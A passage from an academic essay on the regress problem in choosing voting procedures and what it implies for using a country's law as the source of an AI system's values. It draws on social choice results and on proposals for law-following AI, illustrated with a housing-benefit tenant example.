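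But this compares only rules that treat all voters alike. Gafni drops that restriction, and majority rule then looks less secure. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat decide things by majority, and someone suggests letting either Ann or Ben pass a proposal alone. Ann would always get her way when she was in favour and half the time when she was against, so her overall chance would still be three-quarters. The same goes for Ben, while Cat's chance would fall to a half. Ann and Ben lose nothing from the change, and if both happen to vote for it, they outvote Cat. Ann can then pass anything she likes, including a rule that makes her dictator, under which she would always get her way.

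Gafni proved that, with voters like these, only a dictatorship is safe from every such change. The proof covers all rules under which extra support never hurts a proposal and a unanimous group gets what it wants. It also assumes that indifferent people may vote either way. Majority rule would have stayed in place if Ann and Ben had voted to keep it when they had nothing to gain.

In a larger group, even that habit doesn't protect majority rule against every expectation voters might share about future votes. With the habit, Gafni found only three kinds of rule that are safe in all circumstances: dictatorship, majority rule by a committee of three, and systems in which one person has a veto but needs an ally from a given list. But for every system of weighted votes, there is some shared expectation that would keep it in place. Critics and defenders of majority rule could therefore both cite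 these results by making different assumptions about what voters expect.

Voters may also think further ahead. Ben might refuse to help Ann if he saw where the first change would lead. Gafni allowed for this foresight in a computer search of weighted voting rules for four and five voters. Some additional rules were then stable, and they distributed benefits better than the rules that were stable without foresight.

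A rule that people would immediately replace can't settle much, so a group has a practical reason to care about stability. But stability is poor evidence of fairness, and it doesn't help a group choose its electorate. Gafni also modelled a society that can extend the vote from one person to a few and eventually to everyone, and found that electorates of very different sizes can be stable. The all-male Swiss electorate of 1959 was stable for the time being, and women couldn't vote to change it.

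### When all the rules agree in the end

The regress would also stop if it made no difference which rule the group chose. Takahiro Suzuki and Masahide Horita describe how this can happen. In their example, 14 people choose among three candidates. Ten rank them a, b, c and four rank them b, c, a. Plurality and the Borda count both elect a. Anti-plurality, in which each voter gives a point to every candidate except the one she ranks last, elects b by 14 points to 10.

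The 14 people then vote on the three rules. The ten people who prefer a are indifferent between plurality and the Borda count, so they may rank those two in either order. Suppose four of them put plurality first and six put the Borda count first. The other four people rank anti-plurality first, then plurality, then the Borda count. On these ballots, plurality selects the Borda count, while the Borda count and anti-plurality both select plurality. No rule selects itself, but a now wins whichever rule the group uses to choose among the three. Further argument about procedures would be pointless because it couldn't change the winner.

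Suzuki and Horita calculated how often a large electorate could reach this point with three candidates and these three rules. If each voter is equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, it could do so 98.2 percent of the time. If every possible division of the electorate among the six rankings is equally likely, the figure is 98.8 percent. The remaining cases are deadlocks like that of the 100 voters, where each rule elects a different candidate and always selects itself. These figures are high given that, under the first assumption, at least two of the rules initially disagree about 46.5 percent of the time.

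They also depend heavily on the menu of rules, which Suzuki and Horita assume the group has already agreed on. The 100 voters were stuck when they had to choose among plurality, the runoff and pairwise comparison. If they choose among plurality, the Borda count and anti-plurality instead, they may no longer be stuck. C wins under anti-plurality because nobody ranks her last, so two of the three rules now elect C, whom 60 voters prefer to A. If more than 40 of those 60 put the same one of these two rules first, then whichever of the three rules is used to count the votes, the group will select a rule that elects C. The voters' opinions about the candidates haven't changed, so whoever replaced the runoff and pairwise comparison with the Borda count and anti-plurality has made it possible for C to win by common consent.

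Even with the favourable menu, the 60 need some luck or coordination. If they split evenly between the two rules that elect C, a plurality vote still selects plurality by 40 votes to 30 and 30, so A still wins. The headline figures count a case as a success if some way of ranking equally good rules would bring agreement. Real voters also belong to parties and share loyalties instead of drawing their rankings at random, so the true frequency of deadlock could be much higher or lower.

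The more serious limitation for proceduralists is that these voters care only about results. In related work, Suzuki and Horita allowed people to care about procedures for their own sake. They looked for a method of ranking candidates, rules, rules for choosing rules and so on that meets two conditions. If everybody, at every higher level, prefers the rules that lead to one option over the rules that lead to another, the method should rank the first option higher. It should also rank one rule above another exactly when it ranks the first rule's choice above the second's. They proved that no method can meet both conditions for all possible preferences, but that one can if everybody judges procedures only by their results. So the regress is harder to stop among people with convictions about fair procedure, whose disagreement started it.

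### Counting results instead of rules

Dietrich, in *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial* (2005), thinks people who can't agree on a procedure are unlikely to agree on a procedure for choosing one, because there are usually more procedures than candidates, and procedures are more complicated. He suggests looking for a decision that many of their different procedures would support.

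Everyone submits an ordinary ballot and also names the procedure she thinks is right. The group applies each named procedure to all the ballots and gives the candidate it elects one point for every person who named it. The candidate with the most points wins. Suppose that, of 100 voters, 30 favour plurality, 30 the runoff, 20 the Borda count and 20 pairwise comparison. If plurality elects A, the runoff elects B, and the other two procedures both elect C, then A and B get 30 points each and C wins with 40, although no procedure has more than 30 supporters.

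In the terms of the regress argument, Dietrich rejects Referral, the premise that a decision on a disputed matter is legitimate only if a legitimate procedure produced it. He uses "legitimate" to mean that a decision respects the group's own views about procedure. He assumes that a group should decide in this way and doesn't try to prove it. He accepts that the result could be a monarchy if the members want one.

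Dietrich proved that his method is the only one that meets four conditions:

- People may submit any procedure that gives a result for the actual ballots.
- It makes no difference who submitted which procedure.
- If a candidate is among the winners, and one more person switches to a procedure that elects her, she becomes the sole winner.
- Only the results of the submitted procedures count, and the method treats all candidates alike.

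A second version of the proof lets the group exclude some procedures, such as dictatorships, as long as the remaining ones can still produce any result. The theorem resembles Kenneth May's 1952 theorem, which shows that only majority rule meets similar conditions when a group decides between two options.

Dietrich's argument depends mostly on the fourth condition, which people could reasonably reject. In one of his own examples, three people must decide whether to build two houses, one house or none, and each person's procedure gives a different answer. His method declares a tie, though one house is an obvious compromise. He therefore defends the condition only where it would be wrong to assume that some options are closer together than others, which might be the case in an election.

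The method also ignores what people think of the procedures they didn't name. If the 60 supporters of plurality and the runoff all thought pairwise comparison was the worst rule, C would still win. The method is unique partly because it uses so little information. Dietrich accepts that taking account of people's opinions of other procedures would bring back the familiar difficulties of social choice theory. It would again be unclear how to combine people's views, and there might be no good way to do it.

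Dietrich's method also favors one side of the dispute over procedure, as the wealth tax example shows. The tax has 54 votes. Suppose 55 of the legislators believe that a tax law needs two-thirds and 45 believe that it needs a bare majority. Dietrich's method defeats the tax by 55 to 45. But the supporters of the tax thought that imposing a two-thirds rule should itself take 60 percent. The method lets the larger group prevail, so it decides this question against them.

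The method also depends on honesty. If each of the 100 voters names whichever procedure elects her favourite, 40 will name procedures that elect A, 35 will name ones that elect B and 25 will name ones that elect C. A then wins, as in a plurality vote. Dietrich calls the method "highly manipulable" and suggests collecting everyone's procedures before people know what they will be deciding. This might work in a club, but it would be less effective in a legislature whose parties already know which rules help them.

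Dietrich also assumes that everyone has one procedure that she thinks best, which he considers unrealistic even in well-educated societies. He mentions that a committee's views on procedure could replace those of the whole group. Its members might well have thought harder about the matter, but somebody would have to choose them.

### Decisions that people will accept

Abramowitz and Mattei think that fear of an infinite regress is unfounded. They expect people's views about procedure to follow from a few principles, and so to be limited in complexity, rather than to be separate and arbitrary at every level. It is hard to imagine someone who insists on pairwise comparison for elections, a points system for choosing that rule, and plurality for choosing the points system.

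This is plausible about individuals, but orderly opinions can still conflict. Suppose one citizen thinks a bare majority should decide at every level, and another thinks it should take two-thirds at every level. Both views are very simple, but the two citizens will disagree however far up they go. Agreement between people would stop the regress, but consistency within each person doesn't produce that agreement.

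Abramowitz and Mattei also offer algorithms for finding the decision that the most people will accept. In their model, a person may accept a decision because she likes the result or because she approves of the rule. Suppose that 20 of the wealth tax's 46 opponents believe in bare-majority rule, and 10 of its 54 supporters believe in a two-thirds rule. If the tax passes by a bare majority, the 54 supporters and those 20 opponents accept the decision, for a total of 74. If it fails for lack of two-thirds, the 46 opponents and those 10 supporters accept the decision, for a total of 56. The algorithm therefore passes the tax. This approach reflects the fact that people often put up with losing when they think the vote was fair. But the other 26 opponents reject both the tax and the rule that passed it, and being a smaller minority than the original 46 doesn't explain why the tax binds them.

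Abramowitz and Mattei get unanimous acceptance in one setting. A group starts with simple majority and considers raising the threshold by one vote at a time, using the current threshold for each decision. Each member has a favourite threshold and votes for increases that bring the group closer to it. In the earlier example of the legislature, 55 members want a threshold of 67 and 45 want 51. The 55 can raise the threshold one vote at a time from 51 to 56. They stop there because raising it to 57 would take 56 votes.

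Everyone can accept each step, because the losers' own beliefs about procedure give them a reason to. The 55 got the increase they voted for. The 45 voted against it, but they believe in simple majority, and a simple majority was in favour. When the increase to 57 fails, the 45 get the result they wanted, and the 55 have to admit that it would also have failed under their preferred threshold of 67.

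It doesn't single out 56, though. If someone had proposed going straight from 51 to 67, the 55 would have had enough votes, and the 45 would have had to accept the result on the same grounds. The threshold would then have been 67, and a bill with 60 supporters would have failed, though it could have passed at 56. Whoever decides the order of proposals can therefore determine the threshold while everybody remains content by this definition.

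The argument also assumes that people judge a change in the rules by the same threshold they favour for ordinary laws. Some members may want 51 votes for laws and 60 for changes to the voting rule, which is a coherent view. They would vote against raising the threshold to 52, lose to the 55 who support it, and reject both the result and the procedure that produced it. This repeats the dispute over the referendum, which the model rules out by assuming that nobody holds that combination of views.

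A later paper, *Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei 2025), casts doubt on whether this kind of acceptance matters as much as it seems. It distinguishes people who want the result their rule would have given from people who want the group to use their rule. Dietrich's method can satisfy people of the first kind. A believer in the Borda count might be told that the group respected her view because C, the Borda winner, won. But the group never adopted the Borda count. If plurality and the runoff, which 60 people favored between them, had both elected A, then A would have won regardless of the Borda result.

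Abramowitz and Mattei use "counterfactual deception" to mean implying that a group used one rule when different ballots would have revealed that it was using another. This matters most to people who care about procedures for their own sake. They show that when a group includes such people, there may be no single rule that wins the most acceptance for every set of ballots. An organiser could choose whichever rule did best each time, but she couldn't truthfully say that the group had followed the rule she named. For a proceduralist this is a serious defect, since proceduralists want the loser to accept the decision because of how the group really made it.

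## What does the regress mean for choosing a legal system as the source of an AI's values?

A company that trains an AI system has to decide how the system should treat millions of people who disagree about right and wrong. Unlike the organiser of a vote, the company has no list of voters, and these people have never voted on anything together. Some legal scholars think the company should base this decision on the law.

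Suppose a landlord asks an AI agent to choose a tenant and to turn away anyone who would pay with housing benefit, a state payment towards rent. To decide whether the agent should refuse, the company that built it could rely on its own view of what is fair, survey the public, or follow the law. People who favour using the law argue that legal rules are public and workable. They also argue that citizens had a share in making those rules, and the regress threatens only this second argument.

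### Why use the law?

In *Law Informs Code*, Nay (2023) argues that public law is the most legitimate record of a society's values that a computer could learn from. He admits that the law partly reflects who happened to hold power. But he thinks democracies already have an authoritative way of combining people's preferences, which surveys, hired workers' judgments about ethical examples and developers' own beliefs lack.

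An AI agent can learn from contracts and the duties of human agents what the landlord wants it to do. Public law limits what it may do to other people, such as the applicants, who never agreed to anything. Nay doesn't think ethical theory can set those limits. No theory is precise enough to build on, no court-like body tests theories against real cases, and philosophers have no settled precedents. Even if developers all agreed on one theory, they would have no way to get everyone else to accept it and no process for revising it as people's views changed.

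Nay says that choosing an ethical theory for everyone would require something like a council whose decisions every affected person would respect, even when they disagreed. He calls this "not even remotely practical". Legislatures fail this test too, because some people who reject a country's districts or borders haven't accepted its way of making law. Nay asks only that a democracy's institutions be "widely accepted", so he holds law to a lower standard than ethics.

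In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) make an argument similar to Waldron's. They argue that people may never agree on whether an action is right, but a formal process can often determine whether it is lawful. In one version of their proposal, an AI agent would follow the rules that would bind a human in its place, even if those rules don't legally apply to AI. They treat the law as a minimum that developers can supplement with other standards.

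Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors made a similar case in 2025 for AI that refuses illegal orders even from its own user. According to Hernandez Delgado's *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), they argue that the values developers choose may lack democratic legitimacy because developers don't represent society, whereas the political processes behind the law are meant to reflect a broad consensus. Hernandez Delgado objects that laws can lag behind social change, carry the biases of dominant groups and conflict across borders. O'Keefe and his co-authors acknowledge all three problems.

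Boeglin (2026) says in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* that law in democratic countries has a better claim to political legitimacy than any competing set of rules. In a footnote he lists some American shortcomings: a gerrymandered Congress, presidents who lose the national vote and an unelected Supreme Court. He thinks these "pale in comparison" to the objections one could raise against other normative theories. If the law is flawed, he would reform it for everyone, since he doesn't see why AI should follow different rules from people. This is a fair reply to someone who dislikes a particular statute, but it is less useful to someone who objects that the procedure gives her no real chance of reforming anything.

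### Reasons that don't depend on democracy

Boeglin also gives three arguments that don't depend on elections. First, developers already want to avoid legal liability. Second, law gives definite answers. Philosophers can argue forever about whether to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but a court that hears the case has to decide it. Third, statutes and judgments give an AI system many worked examples to learn from. As evidence that lawyers mostly agree about what is legal, Boeglin notes that American appeal courts uphold over 90 percent of district court decisions. That figure probably overstates the agreement, since appeal courts defer to trial judges on many points, but most of the legal questions an AI agent meets will be easier than the ones people take to court.

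Kolt and colleagues add that an AI agent that followed the law wouldn't hack computers or trade on inside information. They also think that publicly known rules would help prevent arbitrary uses of power, including by the companies that control AI. The regress doesn't undermine these arguments. For example, a traffic code is still a good guide for a self-driving car even if the legislature that passed it owes its majority to unfair districts.

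But they could also justify choosing a dictatorship's law. A dictatorship may have a clear criminal code, thousands of published judgments and judges who rarely disagree. Its law would then be as workable a source of values as a democracy's, and its harsher penalties would give developers even more reason to comply. Explaining why democratic law is better requires an argument about legitimacy or justice.

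Some practical proposals leave out legitimacy where it should matter. Boeglin quotes a decision procedure that O'Keefe sketched in 2022, in which the AI refuses to do anything clearly illegal. If an action may be illegal, the AI gets an opinion on the likely legal consequences and weighs them against the benefit to its user before deciding. Boeglin himself suggests that an AI could focus on avoiding serious risks of breaking laws that carry real penalties and that officials regularly enforce.

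This is sensible in a country with too many laws for anyone to obey them all. But suppose a statute forbids landlords to reject tenants on housing benefit, and the government can't afford inspectors. If the statute has authority because citizens' representatives voted for it, the lack of inspectors doesn't weaken that authority. An AI agent that weighs the chance of a fine against the landlord's profit is treating the statute as a business expense, and a proceduralist would object that the vote was meant to settle what landlords may do.

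### One statute under three maps

A developer who takes an AI's values from a statute also adopts the procedure that produced it, as the earlier example of fifty voters in five districts shows. Thirty voters are Blue and twenty are Red. Suppose Blue voters want to ban landlords from rejecting tenants because they receive housing benefit, Red voters don't, and every representative votes with her party.

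| Map | Vote on the ban | AI agent that follows the law |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Blue leads 6–4 everywhere | Passes 5–0 | Refuses the landlord's instruction |
| 2: Blue voters packed and cracked | Fails 2–3 | Carries it out |
| 3: Seats match the parties' support | Passes 3–2 | Refuses the landlord's instruction |

The voters and their opinions are the same under each map, so a developer who adopts the country's law also adopts the effects of its map. The statutes don't show those effects. An AI system trained on the law passed under the second map would find no ban, and might infer that the public sees nothing wrong with turning these tenants away, even though 60 percent of voters object to it.

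Nay's partial answer comes from the legal scholar Richard McAdams. Legislators "risk their jobs" if they defy public opinion, so we can read legislation as a summary of opinion polls, written by people with a strong incentive to get it right. On the second map, though, the three Red representatives can vote against what most of the country wants without risking their jobs, because most of their constituents agree with them. The incentive is also weak on the third map because, although the map is proportional, none of its districts are competitive.

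Many laws would pass on any of these maps. Voters of both parties want to forbid murder, theft and fraud. According to Kolt and colleagues, a 2025 Californian law on advanced AI covers, among other risks, conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The regress gives no reason to doubt the prohibitions on such crimes. But a developer hardly needs their democratic origin to justify them, because surveys, public assemblies and almost any ethical theory would support them. Democratic origin matters more for laws like the ban on rejecting tenants, which are also the laws most likely to depend on a disputed procedure.

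A defender of law can rightly reply that people who agree about theft still need someone to settle the details, such as when copying a photograph for a website breaks the law. This is a good reason to value legislatures. But the parties often disagree about these details, so the question of how voters elected the legislature comes up again.

### Which law applies?

Developers have to choose among many legal systems. Kolt and colleagues list several possibilities: the law of the place where the AI system operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is, or where the people it affects live. They also ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should make the choice, but leave this for future work.

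The Abortion Act 1967 shows how much can depend on the choice of legal system. The Act applied in England, Wales and Scotland but never in Northern Ireland, where abortion remained a crime in most circumstances until October 2019. Suppose a woman in Belfast had asked an AI agent in 2018 to arrange an abortion there, and a Californian company ran the agent on servers in Dublin. Her request would have been lawful in California and unlawful in Northern Ireland. It would probably have been unlawful in Dublin too, because the change Irish voters approved in May 2018 did not take effect until the following January.

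The law where the user lives is probably the natural choice in most cases. But the United Kingdom's Parliament changed Northern Ireland's law in 2019 while Northern Ireland's own assembly was suspended. Someone who thinks the people of Northern Ireland should decide such questions for themselves may deny that the new law had the authority of a fair vote, while someone who thinks all British citizens should have the same rights may say that it did. A developer can't settle this instance of the boundary problem by looking up which law is in force.

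Kolt and colleagues suggest starting from the conflict of laws, the rules by which courts decide whose law governs a case with foreign elements. Courts have long used these rules for cross-border contracts and accidents, so this is good practical advice. But each country has its own version of the rules, and sometimes two countries' rules each point to the other's law. A judge can resolve this because she sits in a particular country and follows its rules. In Hart's terms, she already has a rule of recognition. The developer has to pick one for the AI agent before it can start.

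Within one country, the developer has to decide how to read the law. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Louisiana v. Callais* didn't change the words of the Voting Rights Act, but it changed what they required of the states. An AI system that followed earlier rulings might have told a state official that her map needed another majority-Black district, while one that followed the new ruling might have told her it didn't. Kolt and colleagues include the method of interpretation among the decisions developers face. Some methods rely on the text or its original meaning, and others on the law's purpose. Judges disagree about which method to use, and the choice can change the outcome of a case.

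Hernandez Delgado thinks the choice between letter and spirit is a serious problem for the whole approach. An AI agent that follows only the letter of the law will find loopholes. One that follows its spirit has to work out what the rule is for, which Hernandez Delgado thinks brings back the disputes about values that law was supposed to avoid. This seems too strong, because one can see that a ban on rejecting tenants is meant to protect people on benefits without deciding whether the ban is a good idea. The objection is stronger when legislators voted for the same words with different purposes in mind.

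Both Nay and Kolt et al. count it as an advantage of law that a legislature can amend or repeal a statute when people's views change. But amendments are passed by legislatures elected under the same system as before, so they don't correct for a badly drawn electoral map. An old statute may also remain in force only because nobody has got round to repealing it. Nay suggests that recent legislation may be better evidence of what citizens currently think, but leaves open how much weight to give each law. He also wants developers to consider whether the law expresses the views of historically marginalised groups.

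Both adjustments make sense, but no legislature has enacted the adjusted version of the law. A developer who gives less weight to a Swiss statute of 1959 because women couldn't vote is relying on a view about who should have had a vote. Almost everyone now shares that view, but people disagree about whether prisoners, sixteen-year-olds or foreign residents should vote, and a developer who adjusted for their exclusion would be replacing the country's answer with her own.

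### Who makes the choice?

Nay's *Law Informs Code* focuses on American law. If a developer used American law for its AI agents everywhere, a landlord in Ghana would have an agent whose limits came from a Congress that Ghanaians can't vote for. Neither American voters nor Ghanaians chose this arrangement. However fair American elections were, their fairness would give a Ghanaian tenant no reason to accept the result. Even if American housing law were better than Ghana's, Ghanaians would still lose some self-government, as in Waldron's example of the Queen.

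Boeglin thinks AI could instead follow different rules in different countries, which would avoid imposing one framework on everybody. He adds that some countries embrace racial, religious or sex discrimination, and that he wouldn't like AI to absorb those values. A developer who shares this concern has to decide which governments' laws deserve to be followed, though no procedure in any of those countries authorized her to make that decision.

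The argument from legitimacy is much stronger if Ghana's parliament passes a law requiring AI agents in Ghana to obey Ghanaian law, because Ghanaian voters can then remove the legislators who made that choice. The regress still applies to the parliament's own authority, but no more than when it sets a tax or a speed limit. So the argument seems better suited to persuading legislatures to pass such a law than to persuading companies to adopt one country's law voluntarily. But a legislature elected on an unfair electoral map could pass the same kind of law, and AI agents across the country would then help carry out any statutes that protected the map.

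Few people think an AI agent should obey every law. Kolt and colleagues say it clearly shouldn't comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less sure about a tax law that mainly harms a minority too weak to challenge it through democratic processes. Deciding which laws an agent should obey requires a standard from outside the legal system in question, and Kolt and colleagues mention international human rights as one possibility.

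Human rights documents have a procedural history too. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Iceland's vote counted as much as India's, and most of Africa was under colonial rule and had no vote. This is a weak reason to reject the declaration, which people in formerly colonised countries have often used to support their own claims. But it suggests that the declaration's authority now rests more on its content and later acceptance than on the vote that produced it. If that is enough for human rights, a defender of another source of values can ask why that source needs a democratic origin.

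### Baum's three choices

A developer who instead asks people directly what they value would still face similar problems. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) examines proposals for AI that follows the combined ethical views of society. He shows that the designers must decide whose views to include (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation).

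The designers can't leave the decisions to the AI, because its decisions will depend on how they set it up. Baum says that in a democracy this is the problem of "who gets to vote on who gets to vote".

A self-driving car, for example, could learn from its passengers whether to save time by driving fast or save energy by driving slowly. That would count the passengers' views and ignore those of everyone else who has to live with the pollution. Baum cites a study which found that the way a self-driving car is programmed can change its energy use per mile by 13 percent, a large amount across all the world's cars. It is harder to avoid excluding future generations, who can't be surveyed, and children, since about a quarter of the world's people are under 15.

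Nay quotes Baum's three choices and concludes that developers should follow democracy and law instead of starting again. But a democracy has already made the same choices. It decides who counts through a voting age and citizenship rules, learns what people want through elections, and combines their votes through districts and legislative majorities. A developer who adopts its law accepts those choices, including the ones its citizens dispute.

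Baum instead sees a stronger case for choosing an ethical theory outright. Some people favour combining everyone's views because they think it unfair for designers to impose their own ethics, and others would simply prefer to leave ethics to society. He argues that neither group gets what it wants, because the designers' initial decisions already express ethical views.

This underrates the difference between choosing a procedure and choosing a result. Someone who appoints the referee of a football match has some influence over the result, but much less than someone who appoints the winner. Similarly, a designer who decides to count all adults equally has taken a position, but she may not know what they will say about housing benefit. Baum's argument is more persuasive when the designer can predict the result, as someone drawing electoral districts can. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values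 to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) warns that people could manipulate a society's combined values to bias the AI systems that follow them. For example, a political party that gains from drawing district lines might gain as much from choosing whom to survey.

A designer may also make these choices without noticing. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that attempts to give AI human values often combine different people's views only implicitly. For example, a company that trains a system on its users' ratings gives those users standing and leaves out everybody else.

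### The pie in the forest

The regress came up in a discussion of AI long before anyone proposed training chatbots on case law. *The Bedrock of Fairness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is a dialogue about three people, Xannon, Yancy and Zaire, who find a pie in a forest. Yancy thinks it is simply fair for each to have a third. Zaire claims half. Xannon wants a solution they can all accept, and suggests averaging their ideas of fairness.

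Suppose Zaire says that a fair division gives him half and the others a quarter each, while the other two say a third each. Averaging the three proposals gives Zaire seven-eighteenths, or about 39 percent, and the others about 31 percent each. If he had claimed the whole pie as his fair share, he would have got five-ninths. One reader of the dialogue pointed out that Zaire could exploit the method this way, and that the others could defend themselves by claiming as much as he does. If each of them claims the same share and divides the rest equally between the other two, the average is always a third each. The method then gives Yancy's answer, but only because two of the three have misreported what they think is fair.

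Yancy can also refuse to average at all, and can refuse again if Xannon proposes to average their opinions about averaging. The three are then in the same position as the legislators who disagreed about the wealth tax threshold.

Another reader jokingly asked why Zaire doesn't divide himself in half, collect a quarter of the pie for each half, and merge back together. This would be a practical problem with AI. Baum thinks a sufficiently advanced AI should arguably have standing of its own. If each copy of a program counted separately, whoever owned the most computers could outvote everyone else.

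In the comments, Paul Gowder told Yudkowsky that political philosophers had long discussed whether people can resolve reasonable disagreements by moving to a higher level. He recommended Waldron, and Christiano's review for the argument that this leads to an infinite recursion. Yudkowsky asked how that literature would help someone build a superintelligent AI that was "Friendly", his term for good for humanity. He also asked what the standard reply was to a critic who says "Friendly to who?" or "So you get to decide what's Friendly". Gowder found the question fascinating but didn't know of a standard answer. One of his own suggestions was an ideal democracy.

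Yudkowsky complained that political philosophy is "written for humans by humans", and that the AI he had in mind could answer moral questions only if someone first specified exactly what it should compute. He was right that the two cases differ. A country's citizens can leave it vague where final authority lies and rely on settled practice, but someone writing an exact specification has to specify a final authority. The difference is smaller now, because today's language models learn largely from examples and written principles. Their developers can leave a question open, as drafters of constitutions often do, though the model will still have to do something when a user raises it.

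### How do the alternatives compare?

Baum's three choices provide a way to compare law with its rivals.

| Source | Whose views count | How they are measured | How they are combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's statutes | Its eligible voters | Elections | Districts, then a vote of the legislature |
| A survey | The people sampled | Answers to set questions | A formula the researchers choose |
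| A public assembly | Those who are invited and agree to come | Discussion and votes | The assembly's own voting rule |
| Dietrich's method | A group fixed in advance | Ballots and preferred procedures | Points for the results of those procedures |
| A company's document | Its staff and anyone they consult | Internal discussion | A decision by the company |

A developer can survey people who have no vote, such as foreigners and teenagers, and can ask them exactly what it wants to know. Nay ranks polls as arguably the second-best source of citizens' attitudes, but complains that they cover only mainstream issues, aren't available locally, and give different results when the wording changes. Elections are a crude measure of attitudes too. A Blue voter may support her party because of its health policy but oppose the ban on rejecting tenants. She has one vote for the whole package, so the ban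 could pass even if most of the public disliked it.

Members of a public assembly can hear evidence and discuss a question that no legislature has considered, such as whether an AI agent should carry out an order that is legal but discriminatory. Kolt and colleagues mention a few projects that drew principles for AI from public deliberation, but call them exceptions. Such a process may not settle much, as British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform showed. A company that convenes an assembly also chooses the topic and how members are selected, and it can ignore the result unless it has committed in advance to follow it.

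Dietrich's method of counting results might help people who disagree about which source to use. Suppose that, of 100 people, 40 want the agent to follow the law, 35 want it to follow a survey and 25 want it to follow an assembly. The law allows the landlord to reject tenants on benefits, while the survey and the assembly oppose this. Under Dietrich's method, the agent refuses the landlord's instruction by 60 votes to 40, although the law has more supporters than any other source. But somebody has to choose the 100 people and decide which sources they may name, and the method is as easy to manipulate here as in an election.

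Companies can write their own documents quickly and with AI in mind. Anthropic's original constitution for its Claude models, published in 2023, took principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, as Kolt and colleagues report. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to comply with applicable law and ranked instructions in a "chain of command". Kolt and colleagues object that companies often make such choices with little public input or scrutiny.

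These documents also make the comparison less clear, because a model that obeys the law on its developer's instructions has two sources for its values. A legislature may have made the law, but the company decided that the model should follow it, and unless the law requires this, the company can reverse that decision. Its users can switch to another product, but they can't vote out the people who wrote the document.

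In a reasonably open democracy, nearly every adult citizen has some share in making the law, and those who lose can regularly try again. This gives law one clear advantage over a survey or an assembly that meets once, since neither gives people a later chance to change the result. The advantage is smaller where districts are safe for one party, and it disappears for people who live under another country's law because a developer chose it.

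### What should a developer conclude?

A developer could conclude that law has no special claim to be the source of an AI's values. She could still train her agents to follow it for practical reasons, but she couldn't tell a rejected tenant that democracy had settled the matter. This conclusion fits the ban on rejecting tenants, which depends on the electoral map, but it seems too broad. If a disputed map deprived the ban of all authority over an AI agent, it would be hard to see why a human letting agent should respect it either. Most people who complain about gerrymandering still think they should obey most of the resulting statutes. The developer could answer that a human agent is subject to the law of the place where she works, whereas a company chooses a source of values from many options. This answer works if the company has exported American law to Ghana, but not if it follows Ghanaian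 law there.

Or she could conclude that the regress damages every source equally, so she should compare them and choose the best. Boeglin's remark that law's faults pale in comparison with those of its rivals suggests this approach. But he is comparing law with ethical theories such as utilitarianism, not with surveys and assemblies, which have democratic claims of their own. The comparison also needs a standard. A worldwide survey is better than any country's statutes if including everyone matters most, but statutes are better if it matters more that the losers can try again. People reasonably disagree about which matters more, and the developer would be deciding for them. The regress also doesn't damage every source equally. It is most damaging to law, because law's supporters claim the most for it. A company that openly writes its own principles loses less, because it doesn't claim that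 a fair procedure produced them.

A more cautious developer could follow the law provisionally and leave disputes about procedure to people. Her agents would normally obey the local law but wouldn't treat it as a record of what is just, or treat the absence of a law as evidence of public approval. On the second map, an agent could tell the landlord that turning away tenants on benefits was legal and that many people thought it wrong. It would help citizens campaign for or against the map but wouldn't act on its own to keep or change it. This approach resembles Mac Amhlaigh's presumption in favour of existing procedures. It also fits the view in Nay's *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information* that only human institutions should make new law. Kolt and colleagues raise the related concern that AI systems that help write the law could end up writing the rules that govern them.

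The most serious objection is that leaving a dispute to people often means leaving it to whoever controls the procedure, as nationalists in Northern Ireland discovered. AI could leave such a minority worse off, because millions of obedient agents may enforce a statute far more thoroughly than human officials could. Kolt and colleagues point out that lawmakers have usually written laws expecting officials to enforce them only some of the time, and that breaking the law has sometimes been morally right. British suffragettes, for example, broke the law when they had no vote. An agent that refused every illegal request would have helped the police find them while refusing to help the suffragettes themselves.

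The developer could allow exceptions for people whom the law bars from voting. Few would now object to an exception for the suffragettes, and it wouldn't require her to take sides on district maps or voting thresholds. But it wouldn't help a permanent minority whose members can all vote and always lose. To make an exception for them, she would have to decide how often a group must lose before its agents may help it break the law, and the majority could reasonably ask who gave her the right to decide that.
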